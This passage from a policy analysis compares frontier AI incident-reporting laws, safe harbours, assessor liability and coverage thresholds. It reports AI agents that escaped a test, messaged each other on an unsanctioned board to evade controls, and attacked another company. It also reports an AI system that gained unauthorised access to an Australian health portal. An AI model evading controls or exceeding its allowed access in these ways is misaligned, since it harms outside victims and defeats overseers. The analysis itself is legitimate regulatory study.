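| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Under Secretary of Commerce | Probably, as loss of control |
| RAISE Act | 23 July | New York's financial services department | Only if the deception trigger applied |
| EU Code | 25 July | AI Office | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
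| AI Incident Reporting Act | 27 July | Commerce Secretary | Yes, if the models were designated |
| SB 53 | 4 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only if the deception trigger applied |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 4 August | Homeland Security Secretary | Doubtful, because it happened during a test |

Only SB 53 and the EU rules applied at the time. Under SB 53, California's law, whether the incident had to be reported depends on deception, since the attack caused no reported injuries. METR's investigation found that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. That looks like evasion of OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI could argue that the agents had not deceived anyone, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's exception for tests would help OpenAI less, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit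 deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking.

Moran's bill also has a testing exception, but it applies only if the test alone elicited the behaviour, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail the second condition, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack even if it could satisfy the other two.

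The AI Kill Switch Act excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's systems, but the Act does not define "other structured testing", which might still describe what OpenAI was doing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) connects the bill to OpenAI's disclosure, so it would be odd if the resulting law did not cover the attack. Limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would fix this.

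The difficulty in the EU is that the AI Act may not apply to unreleased models, so OpenAI could have argued that the more capable model was exempt. But GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack would have made it harder for OpenAI to avoid reporting altogether.

The 72-hour deadlines could also have started before 20 July if OpenAI staff already knew enough to suspect their own agents. A law could require developers to record when an employee first raised a concern, so that investigators could check when the deadlines started.

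OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before every deadline in the table. The longer delay was in identifying whose agents were responsible, which a reporting deadline does little to shorten.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the second case, an OpenAI system gained access in June 2026 to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

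Each deadline depends on what the developer knows, so none would have started in June. Even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 3 September, the Code's five-day deadline on 5 September, Moran's seven-day deadline on 7 September, and California's 15-day deadline on 15 September. If it had learned on 1 August, all of these deadlines would have passed by 16 August, before it told Australia.

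It is less clear that any deadline applied. Moran's bill fits best, because it covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. The FRONTIER Act would apply if the access amounted to loss of control, though a developer might reply that the system was still under its control and had made a single mistake. California and New York would not have required a report unless the access led to an injury or involved deceiving OpenAI. In Europe, the AI Office would have had to decide whether a breach in Australia was serious enough to count under the Code, and whether the EU's rules covered the model.

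None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, which is the larger gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have reported to an official in Washington. Moran's bill would let Commerce share reports with other US agencies but would not require anyone to inform a foreign government, and California's list of possible recipients includes no foreign governments. New York can share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but does not have to.

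An Australian agency could do much more with the information than an American one, because it could fix the vulnerability, check the portal's records and warn patients if necessary. Reporting laws should therefore require developers to notify the victim as well as the regulator, unless doing so would help an attacker or obstruct a criminal investigation. For a breach abroad, the duty should extend to the government concerned.

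### Early reports or complete ones

A developer knows little in the first three days after an incident, so a report due then may give the wrong cause or omit the worst part. But if the developer can wait until it has investigated fully, other developers may make the same mistake in the meantime.

The US has argued for years about how quickly companies should report cyber incidents. In 2021 a Senate bill proposed a 24-hour deadline for serious incidents, which industry said was too soon. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 set the deadline at 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, with further reports as it learns more. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, counted from almost the same starting point.

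Congress compromised on timing but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide who had to report and which incidents counted. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and many companies and some members of Congress complained that it was too broad. CISA then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. The duty to report within 72 hours could not begin until that rule took effect, so the dispute over scope delayed reports far longer than any extension of the 72-hour limit would have.

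This favours the FRONTIER Act, which defines incidents in the statute. Moran's bill would require Commerce to decide within 180 days which models and developers to cover, and under the AI Kill Switch Act nobody would have to report until Homeland Security issued a rule. Either process could stall, as CISA's rule did. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a basic definition that applied until the agency finished its own.

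The cyber law's two-stage approach is still sound. On 23 July 2026 OpenAI could have reported that its agents had left a test and attacked another company. METR did not publish its count of the agents involved until 26 August, but officials could have asked whether the test had stopped and whether other systems were at risk without that number.

Moran's bill requires further reports when a developer learns something material. California and New York only allow the developer to amend its first report, and the FRONTIER Act provides a way to amend reports but does not clearly require amendments. The EU Code is the most precise. It calls for an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The FRONTIER Act would be better with a similar schedule, because otherwise a developer could file a vague report on the third day and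 never explain the cause.

Fast reporting does not guarantee that anyone will act on the report. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI's test agents began acting against outsiders, and the institute did not notice at first.

### Would broad definitions flood the agency?

The complaint has some basis. In 2018, soon after EU data protection law introduced a duty to report breaches within 72 hours, the UK Information Commissioner's Office received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to its staff, that they did not need to report anything. These calls wasted time, but the office could still identify the serious cases.

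Moran's bill could swamp an AI agency with reports even though there are only a handful of frontier developers, because its clause on evading safeguards has no minimum level of seriousness. The FRONTIER Act probably would not, provided that officials define loss of control sensibly. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 includes an attempt to get round a safeguard. If the developer detected every attempt, it would have 100 reportable events a day, or 36,500 a year. Five such developers would have 182,500 a year. By comparison, CISA expected about 210,000 reports over 11 years from all 316,000 organisations.

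The bill directs Commerce to minimise unnecessary burdens but also requires a detailed report within seven days of each reportable event. Congress could instead ask for immediate reports of serious incidents and a monthly count of minor ones, with a few examples. Officials would then not have to read thousands of nearly identical descriptions to see whether attempts to evade safeguards were becoming more common.

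The claim that reporting duties discourage developers from looking for faults is harder to test, because the AI laws are new. It is most plausible for dangerous abilities. Under Moran's bill, a developer that tested its model's knowledge of biological weapons might have to report the result, but it could avoid this by not running the test. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) raised a related concern in *Message Incoming*, asking whether a laboratory that found a new danger would tell the government or "quietly patch it up". They proposed a voluntary reporting hub, which would remove the fear of a fine for not reporting but would also let a developer withhold what it found.

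Developers already have strong reasons to monitor their agents for incidents. If an agent attacks strangers, its developer can face lawsuits and lose customers, and a developer that does not monitor its agents may first learn of the attack from the victim. The FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers' frameworks to cover how they identify critical safety incidents, so officials could seek a fine from a company that promised to monitor its agents and then stopped.

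Legislators should pair a broad reporting duty with minimum standards for testing and monitoring. They could also count the deadline from when a developer should have known about an incident, although disputes about that date would be expensive. Limiting how officials can use a report against the developer that filed it could reduce the incentive to avoid finding incidents.

### Which reports reach the testers

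Safety institutes can use incident reports to decide what to test in other companies' models. If an agent escapes from one developer's test environment, for example, an institute can recreate the conditions and see whether other models do the same. But the EU is the only jurisdiction where reports go directly to a body that also evaluates models, the AI Office.

The FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, which contains the US testing centre, but neither gives the centre a right to see them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The centre's evaluators should qualify, but a hostile Under Secretary could exclude them. Moran's bill lets Commerce work with other agencies and share reports with them. It also requires Commerce to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report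 of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, so they could learn of a dangerous model before the centre does.

California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's new office may share them with other government bodies, but neither has to. In Britain, AISI still relies on developers to report voluntarily, though the Commons committee wants a duty to report incidents and near misses.

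To avoid duplicate reports, California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, though New York would still require a copy of every report. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline could satisfy both states if the Act's ban on new state duties left their laws in place. Moran's seven-day deadline would probably be fast enough for California but not for New York.

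The simplest improvement would be to require any authority that receives a report of a serious incident to pass the technical details to the safety institute within a day or two. The institute could begin testing for the same fault elsewhere without the developer's name, so the authority could withhold the name where disclosing it might harm an investigation.

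## Safe harbours for developers that cooperate

A developer that reports an incident or opens its models to testers gives officials evidence they could use to fine it, and may give injured people evidence for a lawsuit. Legislators can reduce that risk with a safe harbour, which usually takes one of four forms:

- A presumption of compliance makes the other side disprove that the developer met its duties. For example, a developer follows an official technical standard, and a regulator that suspects a breach has to produce evidence of one.
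- A shield from civil liability blocks lawsuits. A patient harmed by a certified diagnostic tool could not recover damages from its developer, even if the developer had been careless.
- Limits on use or publication protect what the developer discloses. If it tells a safety institute that an agent escaped from a test, the regulator may not base a fine on that report or release it to a journalist.
- Lower penalties reward prompt self-reporting. A developer that admits a breach within a day might pay $100,000 instead of $1 million.

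A liability shield is worst for victims because it removes their claim to compensation. Limits on disclosure leave the claim in place but can make it harder to prove. California considered a shield and then a presumption for AI developers, but enacted neither.

### SB 813's original shield

In March 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, under which the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", an early version of IVOs, to certify AI models and the applications built on them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage, so the defendant would win even if the victim proved carelessness, unless there was intentional misconduct.

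The defence also covered companies that used a certified system. The committee gave the example of a business that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but keeps its cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the business or the developer. Such a business would also have had a reason not to investigate, because the less it knew, the harder it would be to show that it had meant any harm.

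Consumer lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The Chamber complained of vague terms such as "heightened care". Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary. The presumption would have added little protection for developers, because victims in California negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, and good evidence of carelessness would also overcome the presumption. The bill stalled in committee on 23 May, according to Plural Policy.

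### What California enacted

In October 2025 Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, said that a new version of the bill would change the type of legal protection companies got, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By January 2026 the official summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption, although the document's estimate of court costs was still based on one. TechNet, a technology trade association, now objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

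A weaker provision replaced the presumption in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records an amendment making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with that wording on 9 September, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows.

| Version | Who chooses the assessors | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
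|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The court presumes due care until the victim introduces contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None in the official summary |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a new commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
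| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The law keeps the idea of private assessors whose expertise and independence the state has checked. They may charge the companies they assess market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The certificates are gone, along with a planned commission and a two-tier system of minimum and advanced safety standards. (GovBuddy's summary still describes the commission, but the law does not create one.)

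The Judiciary Committee objected that immunity would leave victims without compensation and weaken the incentive to take care, and McNerney dropped the affirmative defence in response. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not master every industry that uses AI, and TechNet said the two tiers would add to a patchwork of state rules. The final text addresses both complaints, though that does not prove they caused the changes. No committee analysis explains why the presumption was removed.

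The audit provision probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The provision also refers only to the fact that an audit took place. A developer could tell a jury that it had hired an auditor, but the victim could then show what the auditor found.

Developers therefore have little legal reason to hire an IVO, and the law does not require them to. The Judiciary Committee suggested that reassuring customers could be reason enough. An Illinois law may create more demand, because it will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, and those auditors will need credible qualifications. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, but the agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria.

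### The RISE Act's exchange of immunity for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers when "learned professionals", such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use AI to serve their clients. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output. Lummis denied in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this was "blanket immunity".

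The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* would give a developer immunity if it published three things before release: a model card describing the model's training data, test results and risks; the model specification; and a guide for professionals to the model's known weaknesses. The specification would include hidden instructions to the model and the guidance the developer gave to people who rated the model's answers during training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give its reasons in writing.

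This disclosure would be unusually broad, and possibly too broad. The bill has no exception for security, so a developer might have to publish an instruction that showed attackers how to get around a safeguard, or lose its immunity. Nobody would check the documents in advance, so a court would have to decide whether they were good enough after someone had been hurt.

Suppose a model recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a doctor prescribes it. The injured patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, but could sue the developer only by proving something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness or fraud. The developer would also have to keep its documents up to date. If it discovered the dosing fault on 1 March, it would have until 31 March to publish a warning. If it missed that deadline, a patient injured on 10 April could sue if the missing warning had caused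 the injury, but a patient injured on 20 March could not rely on the delay.

The bill would do nothing about most catastrophic risks because it covers only professionals who use a model to serve clients, not, for example, a criminal who uses one to attack a hospital. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction, and the bill will lapse on 3 January with the other federal proposals.

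### The FRONTIER Act protects assessors more than developers

The FRONTIER Act would make an IVO immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, as long as it held a federal licence at the time. Under the U.S. House text, only people who were seriously physically injured, or representatives of those killed or so injured, could sue, and only for "willful misconduct". A company that lost $1 billion in an attack could not recover any of that money from the IVO.

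The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other treatments during health emergencies. Even gross incompetence would not meet this definition, which requires that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk whose harm was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

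Victims would also need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They could not demand the IVO's internal emails until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the case, so they would have to make a plausible claim about its intentions before seeing the best evidence of them. An IVO that had followed its legal duties and the department's guidance could not be liable at all. The 2005 law provides a compensation fund for people whose claims it blocks, but the FRONTIER Act has no such fund.

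Without some protection, few organisations might apply for a licence, because an IVO with $20 million in annual revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. But the bill protects IVOs much more than it needs to. It prohibits them from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, yet the fines in that section apply only to developers. Apart from the rare lawsuit, a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. If the bill instead capped damages and required insurance up to the cap, a careless IVO would have more to lose.

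The bill gives developers no liability shield. It lets states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, which should include negligence law. It also does not reduce fines for developers that report a problem early. Its main concession on penalties is that an inaccurate statement in a release report is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

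The bill would exempt IVO reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. The exemption does not mention incident reports or the regular summaries of risks from internal use, so officials might have to rely on the act's general exception for confidential business information to withhold those. State attorneys general can opt in to receive IVO reports, and a federal exemption would not stop a journalist from requesting a copy under state law. It also would not stop federal officials from using a report to seek a fine, or a court from ordering a developer to show it to victims' lawyers.

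The public version of an IVO's report may omit information where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security or personal privacy, and must justify each omission. It may also omit details of the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could include the most important finding, such as a weakness in a cyber filter. Federal and state law officers can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction within 30 days, but researchers, customers and victims cannot.

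### When a model passes and still causes a disaster

Suppose an assessor examines a model in spring and the developer carries out every recommendation. In autumn, criminals find a new way past the cyber filter and use the model to shut down a group of hospitals. Sixty patients die and the attack causes $2 billion in damage. The criminals are liable, but the police may never find them, and even if caught, the criminals probably could not pay the damages.

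To win a negligence case against the developer, the families would have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the deaths. The developer would use its assessment to argue that it had done everything the experts asked, and it would also blame the criminals. The families would need evidence of something the assessment missed, such as an engineer's warning that managers ignored. They could instead claim that the model was a defective product, and then they might not have to prove carelessness. However, courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product.

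If each law or bill were in force, and the model had whatever certificate or assessment it provides for, the families' position would be:

| Law or bill | Against the developer | Against the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | They must prove intentional misconduct | Apparently the same |
| SB 813, May 2025 | They must produce evidence of carelessness to win in negligence | Ordinary state law |
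| SB 813, as signed | Ordinary state law, with the audit as evidence | Ordinary state law |
| RISE Act | Ordinary state law, because no professional was using the model for a client | The bill provides for no assessor |
| FRONTIER Act | Ordinary state law | They must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence |

The families could not easily sue an assessor under ordinary state law, because they did not hire it and courts often limit what professionals owe to people who are not their clients. A claim against the Commerce Department for licensing a poor assessor would probably fail, because federal law protects many policy judgements from negligence suits.

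A careful developer might therefore win this case without any safe harbour, and the families would get nothing. A safe harbour matters more to a careless developer. If its managers had learned of the weakness in July and done nothing, the families would have a strong negligence case under the law California enacted or the FRONTIER Act. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, they would have had to prove that the developer's misconduct was intentional.

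### What protection does to incentives

The first argument for legal protection is that it would make companies more willing to put safety concerns in writing. If an engineer warns in writing that a filter will fail within a month, victims' lawyers could use the warning against the company, so a nervous company may tell its staff to raise such concerns only by telephone. If the law protects the warning, the company can record it, show it to testers and fix the filter sooner. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* adds that limited protection would encourage companies to adopt safety practices. More predictable liability could also make it easier for new developers and assessors to raise money.

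Protection can weaken the reason to invest in safety, however. A developer's expected saving from a safeguard is:

reduction in the chance of disaster × damages × chance that victims win

A $10 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a $2 billion disaster by one percentage point prevents $20 million in expected harm. If victims would win in court 60% of the time, the safeguard saves the developer $12 million in expected damages, so the developer should install it. If a legal presumption cuts the victims' chance of winning to 40%, the saving falls to $8 million, and a developer that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out. With a complete shield from liability, the developer would save nothing.

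Shielding certified developers from lawsuits would also put more pressure on assessors. A certificate that blocks a billion-dollar lawsuit is worth far more than one that only reassures customers, so developers would have more reason to look for a lenient assessor. The Judiciary Committee feared that certified developers would do only the minimum needed to pass.

Ordinary liability also has limits, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer with $5 billion in assets has little more to lose from a $500 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters moderate harms better than the largest catastrophes, for which safety rules and compulsory insurance matter more.

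### Evidence from other fields

Aviation offers the most useful precedent for protecting reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good system for warning pilots at other airlines.

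The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year and soon handed it to NASA, which could not punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will use such a system, though it is harder to show how many crashes it has prevented. An earlier FAA scheme gives more direct evidence that immunity encourages reporting. Reports of near-collisions rose sharply when the agency offered immunity in 1968 and fell after it withdrew the offer.

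A safety institute could collect reports of AI near misses and share the technical lessons, as NASA does for aviation, while a regulator handled penalties. The aviation scheme doesn't protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits, so it is a much better precedent for protecting reports than for SB 813's original liability shield.

Environmental law has tested lower penalties for companies that cooperate. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the fine for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that used the policy later improved their compliance, but Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as poor record-keeping. Toffel and Short also found that factories were more likely to report their own violations if regulators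 had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A discount therefore seems to work best when the full penalty is a real threat. Halving South Korea's fine of roughly $20,000 would give an AI developer little incentive to cooperate.

Cybersecurity law shows that legal protection may not be enough to get companies to share information. A 2015 US law shielded companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack and exempted what they shared from freedom-of-information requests. Yet the number of these signs shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. One important contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns. Under the stronger protections of the 2022 cyber reporting law, regulators cannot punish a company solely on the basis of its report, and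 victims cannot use the report as evidence, though they can still prove the same facts from other records. The law's reporting rule has been delayed, so there is little evidence of how well these protections work.

In 1994 Congress ended most of aircraft manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the end of manufacturer liability for a plane was associated with a fall of about 14% in its chance of an accident, apparently because owners and pilots became more careful. For example, they flew less at night and filed more flight plans. This offers some support for the RISE Act, since a doctor who can't share the blame with a developer may check the model's advice more closely. It offers little support for shielding frontier developers from claims over mass harm, because the hospital patients in the example could have done nothing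 to make the model safer.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what US nuclear reactor operators owe after an accident, but requires them to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool. Together these now provide roughly $16 billion to compensate victims. After a very serious accident, operators also give up some of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Congress could offer frontier AI developers a similar limit in return for guaranteed compensation. The pool would be harder to fund with about five large developers than with more than 90 reactors, and the limit would weaken developers' incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Charging higher premiums for models with poor assessments would restore some of that incentive, provided that the insurer, not the developer, chose the assessor.

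## The regimes compared on the same two models

A developer owes duties and can claim protections under a law only if the law applies to its model. Two invented models show how much coverage varies between regimes. Model A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and its company earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. Model B took 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth as many, and its company earned $40 million over the same period. Model B is unusually good at breaking into computer networks and needs little human help to do it.

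Assume that both companies are American, train their models in the United States, keep the weights private and plan to sell chatbots and agents worldwide. As the laws, bills and proposals stood in early December 2026, they would apply as follows:

| Regime | Status | Model A | Model B | Disclosure before release | Government testing | Power to block release | Protection for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
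| EU AI Act | Enacted law, in force | Yes | Yes | Notice to the Commission; Code signatories add a framework and usually a model report | Yes after release, disputed before | Can restrict or withdraw a model; power before launch disputed | Code commitments count when setting a fine; no immunity |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Enacted laws; New York's applies from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | Published framework and release report | No | No | California exempts incident reports from public-records requests |
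| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Enacted law, with fines suspended | Probably | No | None tied to release; safety results go to the ministry | No, but officials can inspect premises | Only by ordering a company to stop a breach | None specified |
| Japan's AI promotion law | Enacted law, in force | Yes | Yes | None specified | Only if the developer agrees | No | None, but no penalties either |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding regulations, in force | Yes, as a public chatbot | Yes, as a public chatbot | Security assessment and filing | Yes | Yes, by refusing the filing | None specified |
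| US executive order of June 2026 | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Depends on classified benchmarks | Depends on classified benchmarks | Model access, if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | No | Terms on confidentiality and intellectual property |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | Yes, in the top tier | No | Framework and release report | No; a licensed IVO examines the developer | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO reports exempt from federal records requests; no liability shield |
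| American AI Security Act | Pending bill | Probably | Depends on Commerce's rules | Model, training and test information, deployment plans | Yes, by the NSA | Generally, until the developer carries out recommendations | None reported |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Pending bill | Yes | No | Code, data and weights on request | Yes, by the Energy Department | Only if the developer does not take part | None reported |
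| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Pending bill, without government support | Only with dangerous skills and substantial UK activity | Only with substantial UK activity | No general duty | During inspections | Suspension notices and emergency directions | None specified |
| Commons committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Policy proposal | Probably | Undecided | Safety assessment | Yes | Yes | None specified for developers |
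| OpenAI's framework | Policy proposal | Probably | Unclear | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Yes, by CAISI | No | Federal law would override state laws on the same risks |

Model A meets every numerical threshold in the table. Model B exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but not the 10^26 used in California, New York, South Korea and two of the federal bills. Of the laws in force, only the EU's gives officials a clear right to examine both models for catastrophic risks. Chinese officials could question both as public chatbots, but their standard does not cover whether an agent can hack a network. In Britain, AISI would need each company's consent to examine its model.

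If Model B's company sold only to American customers, no law in force would require it to tell a government about the model before release, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that. The Act's emergency orders apply only to frontier models, so the Commerce Secretary could not use one against Model B even if the model was about to cause a catastrophe.

Model B's company would also lack one of the bill's protections. The U.S. House of Representatives text makes emergency orders the only lawful way to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Model B does not count as a frontier model, so an administration could still use export controls against it.

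The bill's ban on new state duties would make it hard for California itself to cover Model B. Representative Trahan's proposed revision, which Broadband Breakfast describes, would let the state lower its own threshold.

### Training compute

Compute thresholds fail for Model B, but legislators like them because an inspector can check compute without seeing the model. If Model B's company used 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the training run would last 174 days. An inspector could check that figure against cloud bills, electricity use and the chips' own records. Model A's company would have to hide two-thirds of its chip time to make the model appear to fall below 10^26 operations.

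Compute also gives officials earlier notice than any test of the finished model could. Under the EU's notification rule, they would hear about Model B more than five months before training ended.

Efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and danger. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the time before developers could match a model with less compute than a threshold would be:

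months ≈ 8 × log₂(model's training compute ÷ threshold)

A developer could match Model A with 10^26 operations, the threshold, after about 13 months, and with 6 × 10^25, the amount Model B used, after 19 months. Matching it with compute at the EU's threshold would take a little over three years. These estimates are based on how well models predicted text, and hacking skills may improve faster or slower. But even if the compute needed took 16 months to halve, these periods would only double.

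The FRONTIER Act counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If Model B's company used another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the bill would apply. But the total does not depend on what the training teaches, so the company could make the model much more dangerous with 10^24 operations of training on hacking exercises alone and stay well below the threshold.

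A developer can also use one model to write training material for another. A recital in the EU AI Act counts the compute spent on such synthetic data, while the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, does not mention it. If Model B's company had used 5 × 10^25 operations to generate practice problems for the model, the model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's method, but the company could argue that it was still 6 × 10^25 under the FRONTIER Act.

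The bill's wording may be too broad when a company builds on someone else's model. If a start-up downloaded an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and added 10^23 of its own, the combined total would exceed the threshold, and the start-up could become a frontier developer after seven hours on 10,000 chips. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this with a rule of thumb that a company modifying a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

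No method of counting training compute accounts for how people use the model afterwards. A customer can give an agent better hacking tools or let it work on a problem for days instead of minutes, and its success rate may rise without further training.

### Capability

A capability threshold would cover Model B directly, because it would apply to any model with dangerous hacking skills, whatever its size or its owner's income. It could also exempt a very large model without such skills. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill takes roughly this approach in Britain, and the US executive order uses classified benchmarks to choose the models for early government review.

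It is hard to prove that a model meets the test. Suppose a law lets officials examine any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and Model B's developer says its model can't. To show otherwise, officials need a copy without safeguards, but they have no right to one until they have shown that the law applies. After release they could test the public version, but its filters might hide this ability.

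Voluntary access solves this problem only for developers willing to grant it. The American AI Security Act would have the same problem if the Commerce Department defined covered models by capability alone. The AI Incident Reporting Act might too, because its U.S. House text leaves officials to designate the models it covers.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Model B might solve 12 of 40 hacking tasks with basic tools and 26 with better ones. If the law covered models that solved at least 20, a developer could avoid it by testing only with basic tools. Legislators could have officials set the tools, time and number of attempts, and penalise developers for reporting false results, but the rules would need frequent updates. Publishing the tasks would let developers train a model to fail them, but developers would be unsure whether the law applied to them if the tasks were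 secret.

Combining the two tests would work better than using either alone. A low compute threshold, such as the EU's 10^25, could require a developer to notify officials and submit the model for a short screening. Only models with dangerous skills would face a full review or a delay. If 40 models a year crossed the threshold and four testers spent two weeks on each, the work would take 320 tester-weeks, or about seven full-time staff for a year. Officials would discover Model B's dangerous skills before its customers did, and most developers would lose at most two weeks.

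Some dangerous models would still fall below 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials notice them. A law could let officials demand a screening test when they have specific evidence from an incident, a whistleblower or a customer, and let the developer appeal quickly to a judge.

### Revenue and spending

Financial thresholds mainly measure whether a company can afford to comply. Model A's company could easily pay for auditors and a large safety team. For Model B's company, the maximum EU fine of €15 million would exceed its average annual revenue of about $13 million, and even an ordinary assessment might cost it several engineers' salaries.

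The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed that a British law should initially exempt developers with few resources. It argued that rich companies could best bear the burden, and that a wider law would strain the government's own resources and hold back smaller innovators. The paper described the cyber and biological risks of frontier models as limited at the time. AISI's findings on Mythos have since made that assessment harder to defend for cyberattacks, and a small company's model with similar skills could now do serious damage.

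Legislators can limit the burden on small developers without exempting them entirely. Utah's failed HB 286 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations but reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast. The draft Great American AI Act would instead have put a revenue test in its basic definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act dropped that test for its lowest tier, so a company with no revenue would still have to report a critical safety incident if its model was large enough.

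Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it can lag well behind the technology. The FRONTIER Act counts revenue over the previous 36 months. If Model A's company earned $300 million in its first year, $1.2 billion in its second and $4.5 billion spread evenly over its third, it would pass $5 billion only in the tenth month of the third year. It would then have another 90 days to hire an IVO, even with the assessment system fully running. Its most dangerous model might have been on sale for most of that time.

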